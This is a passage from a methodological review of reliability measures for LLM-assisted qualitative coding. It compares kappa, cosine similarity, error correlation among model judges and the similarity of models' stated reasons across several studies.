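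Wang and colleagues emphasise the cosine similarity range from all-MiniLM, 0.45 to 0.76. With paraphrase-MiniLM, the range is 0.58 to 0.73, so the highest theme score is slightly lower and the lowest is much higher. Sentence Transformers' *Pretrained Models*, a guide from the library that distributes both models, advises users to try several models on their own task, because those that do well on public rankings may not suit it. Wang and colleagues report both sets of scores, which few studies do, so readers can see how much the results depend on the choice of model.

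*Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) offers a rough guide to the all-MiniLM scores. It compared the model's cosine similarities with human ratings of sentence pairs, rescaled to 0–1. Pairs that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 had a median rating of 0.42, meaning that the sentences "share some details but are not equivalent". Pairs between 0.6 and 0.7 had a median of 0.60, meaning that the sentences are roughly equivalent but differ in important information. Data Analysis, Data Quality and Project Management fall between 0.5 and 0.6, and Research Context is lower still. The comparison is only approximate, because a theme summary is longer than a sentence and covers several points, but it suggests that the results are rather mixed and that "up to 0.76" describes only the best of them.

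### A rare theme

Data Usage and Data Analysis show how much the frequency of a theme affects kappa in real data. The humans and GPT-4 agreed on 94.59% of the 111 excerpts for Data Usage and 92.79% for Data Analysis, yet kappa is 0.47 for Data Usage and 0.71 for Data Analysis. The percentages and kappas together imply these counts:

| | Data Usage | Data Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Both applied the theme | 3 | 12 |
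| Only one applied it | 6 | 8 |
| Neither applied it | 102 | 91 |
| Expected agreement | about 0.90 | about 0.75 |
| Agreement on yes | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Data Usage has fewer disagreements, but also far fewer excerpts that both sides assigned to it. Nearly all of its 94.59% agreement comes from excerpts that neither side considered relevant, as with the rare privacy code in the constructed dataset. Gwet's AC1 would rank Data Usage higher, at 0.94 compared with 0.90. Kappa's ranking is more useful for a researcher collecting passages on how participants processed their data, because the two sides agreed on only three of the nine excerpts that either placed under Data Usage.

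The kappa of 0.47 is also very uncertain because there are so few shared excerpts. If GPT-4 and the humans had both applied the theme to one of the six disputed excerpts, kappa would have been about 0.59. Data Management's higher kappa of 0.88 has the same problem, because it is based on four shared excerpts and one disagreement. If they had also disagreed on one of those four, it would have been 0.74.

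### What the cosine similarity did show

Wang and colleagues also used paraphrase-MiniLM to compare each of GPT-4's eight matched themes with the human versions of the other seven. The matching human theme scored highest in every case. Dai and colleagues' codebook comparison lacked this baseline. If the scores reflected only the shared subject of social media research, the matching theme would score highest for about one theme in eight.

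The result is good evidence that GPT-4's summaries cover the same topics as the human themes they were matched with. Wang and colleagues had matched the themes by reading them, so the cosine similarities also support their judgment. A researcher with dozens of themes from two analyses could reasonably use the same calculation to find likely matches, then check them by reading.

Themes without a counterpart have no score, so the cosine similarities leave out omissions, as does the kappa of 0.72. Two of GPT-4's themes, "Research Tools and Sources" and "Special Research Areas", matched nothing in the human analysis. The human theme "General Data Description", which covers details such as dataset size and collection time, matched none of GPT-4's themes. It contains 24 excerpts from 13 of the 14 interviews. Scoring that theme as zero would lower the average similarity, but no published figure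 reflects its absence from GPT-4's analysis.

Wang and colleagues report cosine similarity but no kappa for Gemini. Gemini produced 123 codes and seven themes, and its summaries scored between 0.37 and 0.54, with a mean of 0.46. They conclude that GPT-4 performed better. Gemini's themes do look less useful, since one, Information Warfare & LLM Threats, seems to come largely from a single participant's interests. However, Gemini's summaries were shorter, averaging 53 words to GPT-4's 75, which may have affected the scores. With 123 codes, Gemini could also have found many of the passages that GPT-4 missed, and the cosine similarity of the summaries would not show this.

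### Coding every sentence

Wang and colleagues say their agreement results for all 242 excerpts come with significant caveats, and describe them as a baseline for future work. They also acknowledge the small number of participants and the two unrecorded interviews. To measure agreement directly, they propose that humans and GPT code at the sentence level, with every coder required to evaluate every piece of text.

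This would solve most of the problems with the 0.72 and the 0.10. Nobody would have to align excerpts afterwards, a sentence without a theme would be a "no" instead of a blank, and the number of sentences that neither side marked would be known. If a model overlooked half the relevant sentences, each one it missed would count as a disagreement.

Sentences can be awkward units for interviews, though. A participant may take four sentences to describe one problem, and a coder could mark all four or only the clearest one. *Reliability in Coding Open-Ended Data* describes an alternative, dividing the text into "idea units" that each contain a single idea, but notes that interviews are full of digressions and overlaps. Someone would have to settle the boundaries before coding begins.

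Some codes also depend on more context than a sentence provides. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, the model generally matched the human consensus more often on shorter transcripts. For a code called Covariance, it sometimes matched more often on longer ones, probably because evidence of a relationship can be spread across a conversation. Coders can reduce this problem by reading the whole interview while deciding about each sentence.

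Agreement need not be calculated on the same unit that was coded. In the street redesign study, Hausladen and colleagues had the models code each sentence, but calculated kappa over whole turns for the chatbot conversations and over participants for a recall task. The equivalent in LATA would be to check whether both coders found a theme anywhere in a participant's answer. Coders who marked neighbouring sentences would then agree, while a model that missed the theme throughout the answer would still disagree.

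## Six runs of one model on a therapy interview

Jain, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, propose that researchers report both Cohen's kappa and cosine similarity when an LLM does thematic analysis. They ran each of three models six times on one interview and compared the runs within each model. Average kappas ranged from 0.84 to 0.91, which is "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. These kappas are inconsistent with the procedure the paper describes, and agreement between runs of one model is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent coders.

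### One interview and three models

The interview is with a therapist who combines art therapy with ketamine-assisted psychotherapy. The prompt asked for core themes, the therapist's methods, clients' experiences and the outlook for the field, with supporting quotes. Jain and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary, to 0.7 and gave each of the six runs a different seed number. They calculated both measures for all 15 pairs of runs. All three models are now several generations old.

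| | Mean kappa | Range of kappa | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.907 | 0.745 to 0.977 | 95.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.853 | 0.672 to 0.988 | 92.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.842 | 0.604 to 1.000 | 92.1% |

They argue for using two measures because kappa requires exact matches between categories, so it misses paraphrase. One run might label a theme "perfectionist barriers" and another might label it "creative blocks from self-criticism". Software that compares the names would count two different themes, while an embedding model would give the names similar vectors. They include kappa because, in their view, qualitative researchers already know and trust it.

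Paraphrase is a problem for kappa only if researchers skip the matching step. They can match themes by reading them, as Wang and colleagues did with the human and GPT-4 themes.

Jain and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.97 between kappa and cosine similarity, which they take to validate embeddings as a reliability measure. They do not say which data points they correlated. The three pairs of averages in the table correlate at more than 0.999, so the 0.97 presumably comes from pairs of runs.

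### Matching themes by cosine similarity

The framework uses cosine similarity to decide which themes are the same. It embeds every theme description with all-MiniLM, one of the two models in the LATA study, and groups descriptions that score above 0.70. It keeps groups found in at least three of the six runs as "consensus themes". According to the paper, kappa measures whether two runs agree on the presence or absence of each theme.

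A kappa calculated in this way depends on cosine similarity. If "perfectionist barriers" and "creative blocks from self-criticism" score 0.71, the two runs agree on one theme, but at 0.69 each run has a theme that the other lacks, which counts as two disagreements. We therefore expect the two measures to rise and fall together, so a high correlation between them would not validate either.

Grouping can also join two themes that have nothing in common. If theme A scores 0.70 with theme B, and B scores 0.70 with theme C, a rule might put all three in one group, even though the cosine between A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.70² − 1, or −0.02. The paper does not explain how the software handles such cases.

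Some of the published themes are hard to match even when a person reads them. Claude's theme "Integration Framework" covers Internal Family Systems (a therapy that treats the mind as made up of parts), the combination of art therapy with ketamine, and the therapist's habit of offering art as an option. GPT-4o has a separate theme for each of these. Jain and colleagues match Claude's theme to GPT-4o's theme on Internal Family Systems, but it could reasonably match any of the three.

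They also say that "Creative Liberation" appeared in GPT-4o's and Claude's consensus themes but not in Gemini's. Claude's version describes clients who overcome perfectionism and create more freely. Gemini's "Overcoming Creative Blocks", found in five of six runs, describes a client who overcame perfectionist and depressive "parts" and began painting extensively. Most readers would probably call these the same theme.

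### Choosing a threshold

Jain and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.70. Raza, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-TA*, set their thresholds by sensitivity analysis, trying several values and comparing the results. They used GPT-4o mini to analyse nine focus groups with parents of children who have a rare heart condition, and compared its themes with twelve that human researchers had found. They set a separate threshold for each of their three embedding models: 0.56 for all-MiniLM, 0.62 for all-mpnet-base-v2 and 0.82 for sentence-t5-xxl. Separate thresholds make sense because baseline similarity scores differ between embedding models.

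Raza and colleagues' threshold for all-MiniLM, 0.56, is well below the 0.70 that Jain and colleagues used with the same model. Wang and colleagues matched eight pairs of themes by reading them. Under all-MiniLM, six of these pairs score above 0.56 but only three score above 0.70, so the higher threshold would reject most of the matches that the researchers accepted.

The lower threshold, 0.56, has the opposite fault of being too lenient. Raza and colleagues include a "Ground Truth (Human)" row in their results, which appears to compare the twelve human themes with themselves. Half of the 144 pairs pass. Without the twelve pairs that match a theme with itself, 60 of 132 pass, so each human theme matches five of the other eleven on average, although the researchers had considered them distinct enough to keep separate. When an LLM judged the same pairs, only about three of the 132 passed.

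With a threshold that lenient, a human theme could easily match one of the model's themes by chance. For the simplest version of the pipeline, all-MiniLM found at least one match for 11 of the 12 human themes, while the LLM judge found matches for only nine.

A researcher from the original team also reviewed the themes and found that the version of the pipeline with the best overall hit rates produced less useful themes than the simplest version. Raza and colleagues conclude that similarity metrics are not enough to judge the quality of themes.

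*Auto-TA*, a later system, avoids the threshold. *Auto-TA* (2025) takes the cosine similarity between each human theme and the closest LLM theme, does the same from each LLM theme to the closest human one, and averages the two results:

C = ½ [ mean over human themes of the best match + mean over LLM themes of the best match ]

The first half of the score falls if the model misses a theme, and the second half falls if it adds one that the human analysis lacks. The score doesn't require each pair of themes to be classed as either the same or different. But it still needs a baseline, as Dai and colleagues' codebook comparison did.

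Another solution is to compare the passages that support the themes. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *TACT*, warn that when researchers merge codes because their wording is similar, disagreements disappear before anyone calculates reliability. In their procedure for coding with several LLMs, a model may merge two codes only if they share excerpts and describe the same thing. Jain and colleagues asked for supporting quotes in every run, so they could have checked whether two similar themes relied on the same parts of the interview.

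### Checking the kappas

The paper lists how many runs found each consensus theme, which is enough to test whether kappa could measure agreement on presence. If k of six runs found a theme, the pairs that agree are those in which both runs found it or both missed it:

agreement = [k(k − 1)/2 + (6 − k)(5 − k)/2] / 15

For a theme found in five runs, this gives 10/15, or 0.667. It gives 0.467 for four runs and 0.40 for three.

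| | Number of runs that found each consensus theme | Mean pairwise agreement | Reported kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 0.50 | 0.907 |
| GPT-4o | 5, 5, 4, 3, 3 | 0.52 | 0.853 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6, 5, 4, 4 | 0.65 | 0.842 |

Kappa can never exceed percent agreement, so Gemini's 0.907 cannot be agreement on the presence of these themes. Adding the themes that missed the consensus list would not bring agreement up to that figure. A theme found in only one of the six runs has a pairwise agreement of 0.667 and a theme found in two has 0.467, so Gemini's average would stay at or below 0.667 however many were added. The table also reverses the order of the models, since Claude has the lowest reported kappa but the most consistent consensus themes.

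Correcting for chance lowers the figures much further. Krippendorff's alpha on the presence of the consensus themes is about −0.05 for Gemini, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.02 for Claude. These values understate agreement because the list leaves out rare themes, whose absence from most runs would count as agreement. But even if Gemini had also produced ten themes that appeared in one run each, alpha would be only 0.13.

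For all three models, the reported kappa equals twice the cosine similarity minus one, to within rounding. For Claude, 2 × 0.921 − 1 = 0.842. The formula for kappa gives this result if cosine similarity replaces observed agreement and expected agreement is set at 0.5. If the software calculated kappa this way, kappa only rescales the cosine similarity, and the two "complementary" measures provide the same information.

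The fit does not prove this, because two scores related in this way would correlate at exactly 1 across pairs of runs, and these correlate at 0.97. The paper's cosine similarities are also inconsistent. A chart of Gemini's runs shows values mostly between 0.78 and 0.91, too low for a mean of 95.3%. Even if every pair scored 0.91 and the mean included each run's perfect match with itself, the mean would be only 0.925.

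Shortcuts in the software may have contributed to the confusion. When a custom prompt produces many themes, the software compares text strings instead of embeddings and may compare only a sample of pairs. The ketamine analysis used a custom prompt, but the paper does not specify whether these shortcuts applied. The paper links to public code, but its description does not make clear how the kappas were calculated.

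### What repeated runs can show

Even if calculated correctly, a kappa between runs of one model would measure stability, which is how consistently the model repeats its own decisions. Jain and colleagues compare their results with kappas of 0.40 to 0.60 for traditional coding and with LATA's cosine similarity of 0.76. Those kappas measure agreement between different people, and the 0.76 is the best match between a model's themes and a human analysis. Neither comparison shows whether people are less stable than the models.

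Lowering the temperature to zero would make the runs more alike and probably raise kappa, but it would not improve the model's reading of the interview. Extra runs give a more precise estimate of what a model usually answers, but they do not reduce the error that all the runs share. Jain and colleagues say that going from three runs to six cuts the standard error by 41%, though the ratio of √2 they calculate corresponds to a cut of 29%.

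Stability is still worth measuring. GPT-4o found the theme "Process Over Product Philosophy" in three of six runs, so a researcher who ran the prompt once would have had an even chance of seeing it. Someone who reports a single run should know that a repeat might leave out half the themes. Repeated runs of a model also have an advantage over having a person code the same interview twice, because the model doesn't remember its earlier answers.

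Jain and colleagues accept that their framework can help detect a model's biases but cannot eliminate them, and describe its output as a starting point for human interpretation. Yet they also advise that themes found in five or six runs require "minimal human review". They expect biased themes to appear in only one or two runs, where a researcher would notice them. Reviewing those themes would catch an occasional mistake, but a model with a consistent bias would produce the biased theme in nearly every run.

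In GPT-4o mini's analysis of the focus groups on heart conditions, parents wanted simplicity when discussing their child's condition, but the researcher who reviewed the themes said the parents wanted a comprehensive understanding. Raza and colleagues had set the temperature to zero to make the results reproducible, so running the model again would probably have produced the same misreading.

The same reviewer complained that the model gave too much weight to rare, dramatic experiences. Gemini's theme about creative blocks may have this problem, since its description mentions only one client. The theme appeared in five of six runs, so Gemini reliably picked out the story, but a researcher would have to check the interview to see whether other clients had similar experiences.

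### How shared errors raise kappa

Using different models as coders may not solve the problem, because different models can also make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, two coders are each right 90% of the time, and the code truly applies to half the excerpts. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of excerpts. If their errors have a correlation of φ, that share becomes 0.01 + 0.09φ.

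| Correlation between errors | Percent agreement | Kappa | Share of agreed decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 0.64 | 98.8% |
| 0.39 | 89% | 0.78 | 94.9% |
| 0.56 | 92% | 0.84 | 93.4% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 90.0% |

Each coder's accuracy is the same in every row. As the coders' errors become more alike, kappa rises past 0.80, but a decision they agree on becomes less likely to be correct. Runs of one model probably belong near the bottom of the table, because they share the same weights and learned tendencies in interpretation.

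The two middle correlations come from tests of LLMs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The standard was the majority answer of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent judges, where k is the number of models and φ̄ is the average correlation:

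n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

Nine models therefore provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. All nine gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong.

Choosing models from different companies helped little. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 left the effective number almost unchanged, while asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

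Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous. But Kohli also looked at 179 pairs on which at least 80% of people agreed, and the effective number for those was still only 2.67.

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors can be more alike. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to a prompt. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

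Hossain and colleagues also compared judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds. Adding a second judge raised the effective number by only 0.11. Those judges had somewhat different weights. In the ketamine study, a new seed changed only the run, so we expect six runs to add even less.

Less similar models gave more independent information. The errors of a leading model and a smaller open-weight one had an average correlation of only 0.07, and adding five open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the smaller models were much less accurate. The mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone. A weaker model may therefore be useful for finding doubtful decisions, even if a researcher would not want its codes in the final analysis.

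### Agreement among models in qualitative coding

Choosing between fixed answers is more like deductive coding than like writing themes, so these correlations may not hold for the therapy interview. TACT provides more direct evidence about qualitative coding. Choudhuri and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash apply a codebook to 256 online discussions of a programming assistant. Other researchers had already coded the discussions by hand, so the team could compare the models' agreement with each other to their agreement with the human coders.

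They tested a basic version and a fuller one in which another model criticised each coder's decisions. Both versions used the same final codebook.

| | Basic version | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
| Median alpha among the three models | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| F1 against the other researchers' labels | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Kappa with the team's own coding of 50 discussions | 0.79 | 0.85 |

F1 combines the share of the researchers' labels that the models found with the share of the models' codes that matched a label. The fuller version raised alpha by 0.10. It raised F1 by only 0.01, because the models found 130 of the 182 labels instead of 127. A team that looked only at alpha would have overestimated the improvement.

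The changes probably raised alpha partly by making the models less independent. In the fuller version, a separate model first narrowed the codebook for each discussion, so all three coders chose from the same shorter list. Each coder then revised its decisions after criticism from one of the other two model families. The revisions may have corrected mistakes, but they could also have spread one model's interpretation to another.

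Kappa with the team's own coding improved, which suggests that some of the gain was real. But the two people who coded those 50 discussions had designed TACT and helped approve the codebook, so they may have interpreted the codes more as the models did than outsiders would. The other researchers' labels are a more independent test but a harsher one, because their categories were broader and the team had to map its codes onto them. Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that researchers code a held-out sample without seeing the models' decisions and report that agreement separately from agreement among the models.

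## Similarity of the reasons that language models give for their codes

Cosine similarity is more useful for comparing the reasons models give for their codes than for comparing codebooks or theme summaries. When two models code the same excerpt and explain their choices, a researcher can embed the two explanations and measure how similar they are. Tajik, Simon and colleagues did this for nearly 10,000 pairs of coding decisions in *Disagreement as Data* (2026). The explanations were usually more similar when the two coders had chosen the same code.

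### Two agents coding algebra lessons

The excerpts are short segments of dialogue from online algebra lessons, in which a tutor works with a small group of students. The codebook has eight codes, such as "Encouragement" ("Good job") and "Guiding Feedback" ("Not quite. Look for factor pairs"). GPT-4 drafted the codebook, and a researcher refined it.

The coders were two copies of DeepSeek-R1-32B, an open-weight model from early 2025, with prompts that gave them different personalities, such as bold or empathetic. Each coded a segment alone. If they disagreed, each criticised the other's codes and could revise its own, and a third agent made the final decision. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long working text, known as a reasoning trace, before it answers. Tajik and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to embed at most the first 512 tokens of each trace, then calculated the cosine similarity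 between the two agents' embeddings for each segment.

The average cosine similarity between the agents' traces was 0.957 when they chose the same code and 0.904 when they didn't, a difference of 1.16 standard deviations. If the scores were normally distributed, there would be about a 79% chance that a random pair that agreed had more similar traces than a random pair that disagreed. The correlation between cosine similarity and agreement was 0.54.

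| | Same code | Different codes |
|---|---|---|
| More similar reasons | 4,598 pairs (mean cosine 0.965) | 275 pairs (0.954) |
| Less similar reasons | 2,193 pairs (0.916) | 2,680 pairs (0.863) |

Tajik and colleagues do not say what cutoff they used to separate more similar reasons from less similar ones. Each row adds up to 4,873 pairs, exactly half the total, so they evidently used the median. A median split counts half of all pairs as dissimilar however similar their reasons are, so the 2,193 pairs with the same code and "divergent" reasons may not differ much in substance.

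The size of the effect is also somewhat uncertain. The table implies overall averages of about 0.949 and 0.871, but those in the text are 0.957 and 0.904. The pairs are also not independent, because they come from three lessons with fewer than 1,300 lines in total. Many segments must therefore appear several times, which makes the published confidence interval for the correlation (0.52 to 0.55) too narrow. Still, both sets of averages show a clear difference in the same direction.

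### Why comparing excerpt by excerpt works better

In the constructed dataset, shuffling the LLM's decisions left the codebook cosine at 1. Shuffling the traces in the tutoring study would pair an explanation about a greeting with one about factoring, and the average similarity would almost certainly fall. Trace similarity, like kappa, therefore depends on what each coder did with each excerpt.

Tajik and colleagues also measured agreement from the codes and then tested whether cosine similarity predicted it, whereas Jain and colleagues' kappas seem to have been rescaled cosines. Testing against agreement also makes BERT's high baseline less of a problem. Pairs that disagreed had an average cosine of 0.904, which would look excellent in a comparison of codebooks.

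Some of the relationship between agreement and similarity comes from the format of the traces, though. The agents give reasons for or against each code, so two agents that reach the same decision will tend to use the same words. Deleting the names of the codes and the final decision before embedding the traces would show how much similarity remains.

A researcher who has both agents' codes can find all 2,955 disagreements by comparing the codes. The half of the pairs whose reasons have lower cosine similarity contains only 2,680 of these disagreements, mixed with 2,193 agreements. Cosine similarity can therefore only help the researcher decide which disagreements or agreements to examine more closely.

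### Similar reasons with different codes

Two researchers read 45 cases in which the agents chose different codes for very similar reasons. When a tutor said "All right, we got two", one agent chose "Encouragement" because the tutor was acknowledging success, and the other chose "Instruction" because the tutor was directing attention to progress in the task. In another case, a tutor told a student to "use what you learned from the first one and do the second one". Both agents coded this as a reference to prior knowledge, but only one also coded it as an instruction. The other considered that code but doubted whether two codes could apply.

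These cases are useful for revising a codebook because the agents' traces mention the same details but end in different codes. A rule about when to apply two codes could settle the second example. Because embeddings are insensitive to negation, they may even help to find such cases. One trace mentions "Instruction" but rejects it because the student was speaking. A trace that covered the same points but accepted the code would be worded similarly, so the cosine similarity between the two would be high.

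### The same code for different reasons

The researchers also sampled 120 cases in which the agents chose the same code for different reasons. They found that "Guiding Feedback" covered confirming an answer, correcting it and explaining a step, which might be a reason to split the code. However, many of their examples come from different utterances. "How you doing?" and "Have a good day" are both greetings, but the reasons for coding them would differ even if the agents agreed completely on each. A researcher could see this variety by reading the excerpts under each code.

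Some scores were low only because the agents wrote differently. One agent went through every code in turn, while the other mentioned only those that applied. The sampled cases also had cosines between 0.55 and 0.78, far below the group's average of 0.916, so they are weak evidence about the typical pair in that group.

Comparing reasons may capture something that comparing labels misses, and a study of human annotators gives this idea some support. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) compared the reasons that annotators gave when judging how one sentence relates to another. The cosine similarity of their explanations was more closely related to the type of reasoning they used than to the label they chose, although the paper calls this finding tentative.

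### The link with human reliability

The abstract of the tutoring study says that similarity of reasoning "correlates with human coding reliability", but the paper reports no such correlation. Tajik and colleagues compared the spread of cosines for each code with the code's kappa in *ChatGPT for Education Research*, by Barany, Nasiar and colleagues, where two people had applied the same codebook. The cosines were tightly clustered for codes with high kappas and more spread out for several codes with lower kappas.

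Those kappas come from the second of two rounds. In the first, the coders worked from the codebook alone. They then met more often than planned to discuss their disagreements, and coded 150 lines of a new lesson.

| Code | Human kappa, round 1 | Human kappa, round 2 | Spread of cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | 0.43 | 0.85 | Narrow |
| Encouragement | 0.12 | 0.80 | Narrow |
| Time Management | 0.31 | 0.72 | Not described |
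| Aligning to Prior Knowledge | 0.40 | 0.66 | Wide |
| Guiding Feedback | 0.05 | 0.66 | Wide |
| Instruction | 0.21 | 0.66 | Wide |
| Technical and Logistics | 0.09 | 0.66 | Not described |
| Checking Understanding/Engagement | 0.45 | 0.60 | Wide |

The codes rank in almost unrelated orders by kappa in the two rounds, with a rank correlation of about −0.04. "Checking Understanding/Engagement" had the highest kappa before discussion and the lowest after it. The spread of cosines matches the second round reasonably well but the first round badly. The first round is arguably the fairer comparison, because the agents, like the coders in that round, had only the written codebook when they first coded each segment.

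Agreement between the agents also doesn't show that their codes were right. In *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains*, Borchers, Tajik and colleagues (2025) tested the same kind of system on the same lessons and found that DeepSeek-R1's final codes matched the human ones on 90.0% of yes-or-no decisions. But the average code applied to only 7.6% of segments, so a coder that never applied a code would have matched on about 92.4% of decisions.

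### Debates between coders

Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, studied disagreement between LLM coders on four datasets: classroom dialogue, human rights cases, open-ended interview answers and medical abstracts. They chose five codes from each dataset and 500 excerpts per code. Two coders, both using GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, decided whether each code was present, absent or undecidable, and gave reasons. The coders debated conflicting decisions for up to three rounds. When they agreed, they wrote a rule for similar cases. Afterwards, both coded everything again with the debates and rules in their prompts.

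Kappa between the coders was above 0.85 for every code, but F1 against the human labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.89, averaging 0.68. Both coders were the same model at temperature zero, so a high kappa was unsurprising, and they could easily share errors. Average accuracy was only 0.60 on excerpts where the coders disagreed or at least one was undecided, so disagreement was a reasonable guide to which excerpts needed checking.

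Coders tended to be more accurate when they recoded the data after longer debates (effect size 0.168) and after debates that resolved a smaller share of the conflicts (effect size −0.139 for the share resolved). Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguing about borderline cases clarified what each code included. This is compatible with the low accuracy on disputed excerpts, because debating a hard excerpt can produce a rule that helps with many others.

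The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Kim and Mitchell observed the length of the debates but did not vary it, and codes that provoke long debates may differ in other ways. Accuracy was also lower where the coders had resolved more of their conflicts correctly, which is odd if better understanding of the codes caused the improvement. Borchers and colleagues did vary the conditions in the tutoring experiments, and discussion rarely helped. Of 70 statistically significant differences between discussion and a single agent, 65 favoured the single agent. However, their agents used discussion to settle the codes for individual segments and did not derive rules for recoding the whole dataset.

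Kim and Mitchell's results suggest that similarity between coders' reasons is not a reliable sign of quality, although the study did not measure it. They describe cases in which one coder quickly accepted the other's interpretation and both ended up wrong. The two coders' reasons would presumably have been very similar. Coders also restated each other's arguments before rejecting them, which can raise cosine similarity without producing agreement. It is safer to compare the reasons that coders write before they see each other's.

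### Predicting where people disagree

*Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tests more directly whether the similarity of models' reasons predicts disagreement among people, using 1,000 social media posts that several people had rated for hate speech. Five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano decided whether to keep or remove each post, with prompts that emphasised different concerns, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Before running the test, Wawer and Chudziak used 200 other posts to choose a similarity cutoff of 0.72.

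| Agents' decisions | Reasons | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least four of five agree | Less similar | 197 | 0.34 |
| At least four of five agree | More similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Split three to two | Less similar | 635 | 0.73 |
| Split three to two | More similar | 127 | 0.81 |

They then used the agents' votes and the similarity of their reasons together to find the quarter of posts on which people disagreed most. This gave an F1 of 0.59, compared with 0.50 for votes alone and 0.51 for similarity alone. Flagging every post would have scored 0.40. The reasons added useful information to the votes. The gain was about as large with two other models, but it disappeared when all five agents had the same prompt.

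Surprisingly, people disagreed more about posts for which the agents gave similar reasons, whether or not the agents agreed. A researcher who assumed that similar reasons meant an easy case would have skipped the 41 posts in the second row, even though people disagreed more about them than about those in the first. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's correlation of 0.38 between less similar reasons and more human disagreement across all posts. A researcher can't safely assume which way the relationship runs in a new project.

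Disagreement between models' codes can also identify difficult texts, without any written reasons. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students code 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement by the chance that two randomly drawn models would give a text different codes. In the studies where the students were more reliable, the chance was 7.5% for texts on which the students were unanimous and 25% for texts on which they disagreed. In the other studies, it was 8.5% and 23.9%. Anyone proposing to embed reasons should show that doing so improves on this simpler method. Wawer and Chudziak compared their method with six alternatives, none of which used disagreement between different models.

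### Choosing excerpts for human review

For now, cosine similarity between the models' reasons is best used to decide which excerpts a researcher reads first. The researcher can start with excerpts that the models coded differently. If the reasons for those codes are very similar, the codebook may not separate the codes clearly. Excerpts with the same code but unusually different reasons can come next. The researcher should also read a random sample of the rest, because no measure of disagreement will detect a mistake that all the models make for the same reason.

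The cosine cutoff has to come from human-coded data in the same project, since 0.72 is above average for one embedding model but would be extremely low for BERT. People can judge reasons as well as codes. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), annotators explained their judgments of the same statement twice, once with a text as evidence and once with an image. Two researchers independently classified 101 pairs of explanations by whether the label and the reason had changed, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.74. Of all 850 pairs, 157 kept the label but changed the reason. A few hundred such classifications would show whether a low cosine indicates a different reason or only different wording.

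It is less clear whether the stated reasons reflect how the model chose its code. Wawer and Chudziak warn that models may produce justifications after the fact. Borchers and colleagues read 900 turns of discussion between agents running a smaller model, OpenHermes, and found a rationale in only about 80. Agents changed codes without explanation and sometimes discussed dialogue that was not in the segment.

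An invented reason can still be useful for choosing excerpts if it predicts where people will disagree. It is a much bigger problem if the researcher wants to revise the codebook based on what the models wrote. One way to check a reason is to change the detail that the model cited. If a model writes in its trace that "Instruction" doesn't apply because a student is speaking, the researcher can relabel the speaker as the tutor and see whether the code changes.

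## Open coding without a shared codebook

Kappa and alpha require all coders to use the same list of codes, but open coding has no such list. Chen, Lotsos and colleagues (2024), in *A Computational Method for Measuring “Open Codes” in Qualitative Analysis*, give an example from an online community for physics teachers. A designer asked whether a class had internet access. The teacher replied that it generally didn't, because the school had disabled the network after an adult image popped up during an open class. Four people coded this reply with labels that included "humor", "personal anecdote" and "sharing information for design". GPT-4o, coding line by line, chose "internet restriction", "classroom environment", "security concern" and "past incident".

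Any kappa for these labels would depend on how someone matched them. The model and the people agree on one code if "past incident" means the same as "personal anecdote", but they may agree on none if it doesn't.

Even after careful matching, it can be unclear what a missing code means. When coders share a codebook, leaving a code off an excerpt means they decided it doesn't apply. Without one, GPT-4o may never have considered whether the teacher was joking. In that case, recording a "no" for humour would treat a difference in what the coders were looking for as a disagreement about the excerpt.

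### The debate over agreement statistics in HCI

The one-in-nine figure from McDonald and colleagues covers papers from CHI, the main HCI conference, and CSCW, a conference on cooperative work and social computing. Of the 251 papers that described their analysis, 32 reported agreement as a statistic or a percentage, which is closer to one in eight. Seventeen used Cohen's kappa and three used Krippendorff's alpha. Many more papers (139) described some way of reaching agreement, such as discussing codes until the team was satisfied.

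| Term used in the paper | Papers | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 27 | 10 (37%) |
| Grounded theory | 44 | 6 (14%) |
| Open coding | 85 | 9 (11%) |
| Thematic analysis | 65 | 4 (6%) |
| Ethnographic | 13 | 0 |

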